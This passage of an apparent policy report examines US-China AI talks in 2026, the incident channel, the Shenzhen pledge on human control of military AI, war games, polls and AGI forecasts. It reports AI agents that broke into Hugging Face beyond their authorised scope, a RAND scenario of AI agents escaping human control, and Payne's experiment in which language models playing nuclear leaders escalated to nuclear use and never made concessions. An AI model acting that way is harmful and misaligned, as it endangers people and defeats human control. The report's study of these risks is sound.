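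The American government also set limits on the talks from the start. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China was no more willing to accept outside control. When other world leaders proposed controls on AI in September, neither country joined them, according to UNN.

### How an incident channel would work

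The fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several possible triggers:

- An agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought this a likely case.
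- An incident causes serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This was the kind that Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on.
- An incident affects the command of nuclear weapons or similarly critical systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of it should reach both leaders quickly.

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had instead broken into a Chinese company, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders operating from an American system and might well have suspected an intelligence agency. Washington could have promptly told them that the intrusion was an accident and whom to contact to stop it.

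But Washington couldn't have sent that message in time. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were responsible, and the government could hardly have known sooner. Triolo told VOA that each country would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel.

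A message would also have to be believable. Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the victim of a break-in may not be able to tell them apart. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to blame an escaped agent. To prove an accident was genuine, a company might have to hand over logs that reveal how its models work, which it would be especially reluctant to show a rival government. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information.

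In a speech reported on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent was still describing the channel as a work in progress. He also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be a modest but practical benefit. A good test of whether an agent stays within its authorised scope would help both American and Chinese developers, and sharing it need not reveal how to build a better model.

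### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

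The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which took its account from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints both versions, and only Bessent's refers to military decisions.

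Xi's words, as Xinhua reports them, apply to all AI, including a civilian agent that escapes from a laboratory, but they are an appeal, not an agreed rule. Bessent describes an agreement that covers only the armed forces. If China's government later denied having accepted a military rule, Xinhua's account would not contradict the denial.

Even Bessent's version contains two promises, one covering "any" military decision made by AI and the other only "major" actions. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but might be allowed under the second. He also said only that a human must be "involved", a standard that an officer would meet by glancing at a name on Lavender's list before approving a strike.

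Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise would work. Even if they did, compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a strike ordered by a person and one chosen by software may look the same from outside. The United States gave up little by making the promise, because its commander in the Iran war had already said much the same. The promise would become harder to keep if jamming or a lack of time made human approval a disadvantage in battle, as jamming already has for drone pilots in Ukraine.

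Trump and Xi did not seem to agree about AI outside the armed forces. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Trump also said they both thought guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

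At that summit, held on the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. Nuclear powers have decades of practice negotiating limits on weapons they can count. If these three could not agree to begin arms-control talks, enforceable limits on AI are unlikely to come soon.

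### What the promises are worth

| Commitment | Binding? | Can others check it? | Costly to keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses, August and September 2026 | No | They can see that a release is missing, but not whether training has stopped | Yes, in time and sales |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators | No | Yes, if the evaluators can publish what they find | Somewhat, since outsiders may see secrets or cause delays |
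| White House Accord | No | Only if the auditors report to someone outside the company | Not very |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | No | No | Not very |
| US–China incident channel | No | Only once an incident becomes known in some other way | Little in calm times, but a lot when a warning would reveal a secret or a mistake |
| Human control of military AI, as Bessent described it | No | No | Little now, but perhaps a lot in a war |

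Of these steps, only the companies' pauses clearly required anyone to give something up, and the companies did not have to sign anything to make them. Governments have so far given up almost nothing under their agreements with each other. This supports the sceptics, who think Washington and Beijing are talking about safety while competing as hard as before.

The timing of the November chip rule supports them too, because Washington announced it three days before Trump and Xi met. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen even though their departments had helped draft the rule. On his return, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said the promise about human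 control had "nothing to do with competition".

Beijing may have had its own reasons to be agreeable. The Straits Times describes Xi's unusually warm welcome as an attempt to keep the chip dispute from getting worse. His concern about AI was not new, since he had called for human control of it in Washington in September, before the new chip rule, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. But wanting fewer export controls would also give him a reason to sound responsible.

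People who value the incident channel can accept all of this. They want it because the rivalry continues, and governments that distrust each other are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was worth having even though both went on building missiles.

A more serious objection is that a government may not answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff might be more likely to answer each other, because using their channel would not be a political gesture by a senior leader. Using it regularly for minor incidents would also give each side some evidence of whether the other's warnings are true.

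Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that cooperation is difficult because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of CSET thinks a realistic aim is just to compare what each country fears from advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce the danger. Neither expects the talks to slow AI development, and nothing the two governments have agreed to would slow it.

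The fourth meeting of the year is due at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* lists the summit's main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported in July that the United States had already cut back the agenda. At the summit, Trump and Xi still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Defining an incident, or requiring companies to report one, would be a small result by comparison, but the channel cannot do much without these steps.

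## War games, experiments and opinion surveys

Researchers have rehearsed crises in which a government must warn a rival about an AI accident, though no government has yet had to do so through the new incident channel. They have also put AI models in command of imaginary nuclear powers, tested whether people trust software too much, and asked the public whether safety matters more than being ahead of China. Unlike historical cases, these methods can isolate a single decision, but participants don't have to live with the results.

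### Rehearsing an AI crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". In the best-documented ones, 10 to 16 people play the president's senior national-security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The crisis takes a new turn halfway through. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and described the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

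*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these crises. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading through networks worldwide. RAND ran the scenario four times in 2025 with 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

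The participants' advice about China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If Beijing was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China to join an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw that they could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time.

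OpenAI was similarly slow to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Delays like this support the case for an incident channel, because a government is most likely to blame the wrong party in the first days. But everyone in the exercise played an American, so it could not test whether Beijing would believe Washington's explanation.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another RAND exercise, this one about the race itself. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has already achieved AGI and asks for government support.

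Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought that being first would bring a special advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

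Everyone received the same intelligence, so their disagreement came largely from what they already believed about AGI. The exercise therefore illustrates the formal models' point that a state's choice depends on how bad it thinks coming second would be. It is not evidence that China will start such a programme, because the scenario assumes it. The sum also exceeds Rhodium Group's estimate of all Chinese companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026.

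Whoever writes a scenario decides which danger the players will think about. Donors concerned about catastrophic AI, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, helped fund RAND's work on these exercises, although RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions about a different danger in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and the officials had to respond as members of a cabinet.

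Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game in which players lead governments and technology companies as AI improves. Across 43 games over four years, its facilitators found that players competed for researchers, computing power and data, and that racing made the game world less stable. Disruptions to chip supplies were also destabilising, and they slowed AI development without stopping it. American export controls seem to have had a similar effect on China.

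In the game, American technology companies often clashed with American leaders over autonomous weapons but reached agreements about policy or resources. In reality, Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to reach an agreement and went to court. Players with an afternoon to finish a game may compromise more easily than a company whose reputation is at stake. The findings also rest on facilitators' impressions of a game whose rules assume that AI will become very powerful.

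### AI models in command of nuclear weapons

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate conflicts in simple war scenarios. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a longer test at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played one another as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

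On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its real action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to imitate an accident or an unauthorised attack, and only the side whose move was changed knew.

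The table below converts Payne's percentages into numbers of games. Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the threat of a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
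| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

*Tactical* nuclear weapons are for use against forces in the combat area, while *strategic* ones threaten the enemy's homeland. In the main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to the accident rule, which made already extreme choices even worse, but in some footnotes he describes them as the model's own choices. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

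GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won six games. A player that is losing and running out of time has more reason to gamble, as the theory of preventive war also predicts. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

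The models made about 650 choices and never picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When they de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

Real leaders have behaved differently. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while the models used one in 32 of 42 appearances. Leaders also make concessions. In 1962 Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

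There are several reasons not to treat a model's choice as a forecast of a government's. A language model produces text that suits the role in its instructions, and Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk. Because the crisis is a game, no one dies if the model chooses badly. The model also decides alone, whereas a president has to persuade advisers, generals and allies, any of whom may object or delay. Payne's games always had a winner, but both sides can lose a nuclear war. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in the same simulated US-China crisis.

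The results matter more for the advice models might give. The Pentagon has already used Claude to support operations in a war. If a user asked a model for options in a crisis and it never proposed a concession, the user might overlook one. But Payne asked models to act as leaders, not to advise them. The answers could also change with the instructions or with a newer model. A better test would give the same crisis to officers with and without a model's help and compare their decisions.

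### When people trust the machine too much

A bad recommendation does less harm if the person receiving it notices the mistake. Psychologists use *automation bias* to mean the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement would have been better. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied whether people rely on AI too much or too little in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing a recommendation from either a human or an AI. This showed who changed a right answer to a wrong one and who ignored good advice.

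People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and descriptions of the adviser as highly tested or competent also made a difference.

Short training courses may be risky, since an officer who has learned just enough to use a system may rely on it more than one who has never seen it. This also weakens the promise of human control over military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

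However, the people who looked at pictures of aircraft were members of the public rather than officers, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. Soldiers may be more careful because lives are at stake, or less careful because they are tired and short of time. The very short reviews that Israeli officers described for Lavender are consistent with automation bias, but commanders had also set the pace and decided how much checking to require. Better knowledge of AI will hardly help an officer who has no time to check.

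### Whether talk of a race changes opinions

Lobbyists who invoke China assume that the word "race" makes people less willing to regulate AI. Researchers could test this by describing the same safety rule to two randomly chosen groups, telling only one about a race with China, and asking both whether they support the rule. There seems to be no published experiment of exactly this kind.

The closest is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. It surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some people then read one of three short articles:

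- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national-security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the same risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. They also said whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

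Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead of China changed little. Even the people who read no article had just learned that a race was beginning, so the experiment tested the effect of an extra message, not whether talk of a race has any influence. Its questions covered military spending and cooperation but left out domestic regulation.

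On average, Americans weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Many evidently saw no contradiction in arming against China while cooperating with it. Washington did roughly the same in November 2026, when it tightened chip controls three days before a summit. The Musk article made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The article quoting Hawking warned of the same danger but did not have this effect, so the result may depend on the speaker or the exact wording. GovAI (2019) called its own findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

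### Being ahead or being safe

Polls can make Americans look either eager to win the race or unwilling to pay for victory, depending on the question.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Because 72 per cent chose 6 or higher, RAND concluded that the public considers AI a competition the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults that offered answers in words instead of numbers. Only 43 per cent called leadership extremely or very important.

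Opinion may have changed in the year between the surveys, but the difference could also be due to the cut-off each organisation used. In RAND's survey, 45 per cent gave a score of 9 or 10, which is close to Pew's 43 per cent. A score of 6 is barely above the middle of the scale and may mean little more than "somewhat important", which another 34 per cent answered in Pew's survey.

Neither question mentions a cost. When pollsters ask people to choose between leadership and safety, most choose safety.

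| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important it is for the US to lead the world in developing and using AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, April 2026 | Whether to have stricter AI rules, even if that might give China the lead | A majority preferred stricter rules |

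TIME reported an earlier poll in which a large majority of voters in both parties were also sceptical of racing ahead without regulation to compete with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes similar results from a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign. The group had an interest in the result because it represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens.

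These polls probably overstate how much people would give up for safety. "Stricter rules" sounds reasonable, and respondents can endorse it without giving anything up, while losing the lead to China is only a possibility in the question. A pollster who asked about slower medical research or a weaker army might get a different answer. But lobbyists who say the public wants to win whatever the sacrifice have even less evidence, since the pollsters who found strong enthusiasm for leadership didn't ask what people would sacrifice for it.

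Politicians in both parties have used the race argument, but their supporters differ on the importance of leading in AI. Pew Research Center found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered it extremely or very important. Views also differed by age, with 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

The House voted to ban state AI laws and Trump rejected guardrails, even though the majority prefers stricter rules. Politicians may still be reading the polls correctly. Many voters who want stricter rules may not care enough about AI to change their vote, whereas companies that oppose a particular rule will spend money to defeat it.

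Americans' choices as consumers also differ from their survey answers. In RAND's survey, 38 per cent rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 10 out of 10. A few months earlier, DeepSeek's chatbot had become the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores. Some people who downloaded it were presumably worried about China too, but the app was free and national leadership in AI seemed like someone else's responsibility.

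### What people believe about who is ahead

Pew Research Center found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI, while 12 per cent thought the United States was. Another 18 per cent considered the two countries equal, and a third were not sure. People who use chatbots were no less likely than others to put China ahead.

Most market data contradict this belief. Some respondents may have been thinking of a defensible measure, such as factory robots or downloads of recent open models, but the question doesn't require one.

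The belief that China is ahead is not new. In GovAI's 2018 survey, 52 per cent rated China's AI research as above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 per cent for the United States, although each person rated only one of the countries. Americans made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. A public that thinks it is losing may support spending that a better-informed one would not, but the sceptics of racing in the 2026 polls show that people can believe China is ahead and still prefer stricter rules.

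Public opinion in China is much harder to gauge. In a survey of students at leading Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation in 2024, 85 per cent agreed that the government should regulate AI and only 6 per cent disagreed. A similar share of American adults, 82 per cent, supported government regulation in a 2022 poll by Harris and MITRE. But only 55 per cent of Americans in a 2023 Monmouth University poll wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way another agency regulates medicines.

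The two American polls show how much support can fall when a question names a specific institution. "Regulation" also means something different in China, where it includes censorship, and students may hesitate to tell a stranger that the state should do less. The Chinese survey is still evidence against the idea that the next generation of Chinese engineers and officials wants to develop AI without restraint. But students at top universities don't represent the whole country, and the question did not ask them to choose between being careful and staying ahead of the United States. Without comparable answers from both countries, nobody can say which public is more willing to slow down.

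### When experts expect AGI

Participants in Predd and colleagues' exercise based their advice partly on how much time they thought they had. The dispute in Washington over selling chips to China depends on the same question.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, reported much later dates than Amodei's 2026 or 2027. It surveyed a panel of AI experts and a group of *superforecasters*, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

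Someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 per cent, or half of 80. But the institute's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could transform warfare or AI research long before it met that standard, so some of what supporters of racing fear could happen early even if AGI arrives late. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

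Wording affects experts' answers too. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the 2023 survey that produced the date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task. It asked other participants when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast gave even odds only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. It suggests that many researchers have no settled view of when AGI will arrive, and that a single median date is more precise than their answers justify.

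The existential case for racing depends on AGI arriving soon enough for today's lead to matter, and the median forecasts do not support that. Governments have mostly acted as if they agreed with those forecasts, most clearly in their decisions about chip sales. American companies have committed enormous sums to computing power, which is consistent with a belief in early AGI, but they also need computing power to serve their customers.

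A median forecast doesn't show the chance of an early surprise. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027. A government could reasonably prepare for that risk without accepting that it must race. Even when RAND's scenario put a Chinese AGI only 12 months away, participants disagreed about whether to speed up or seek an agreement.
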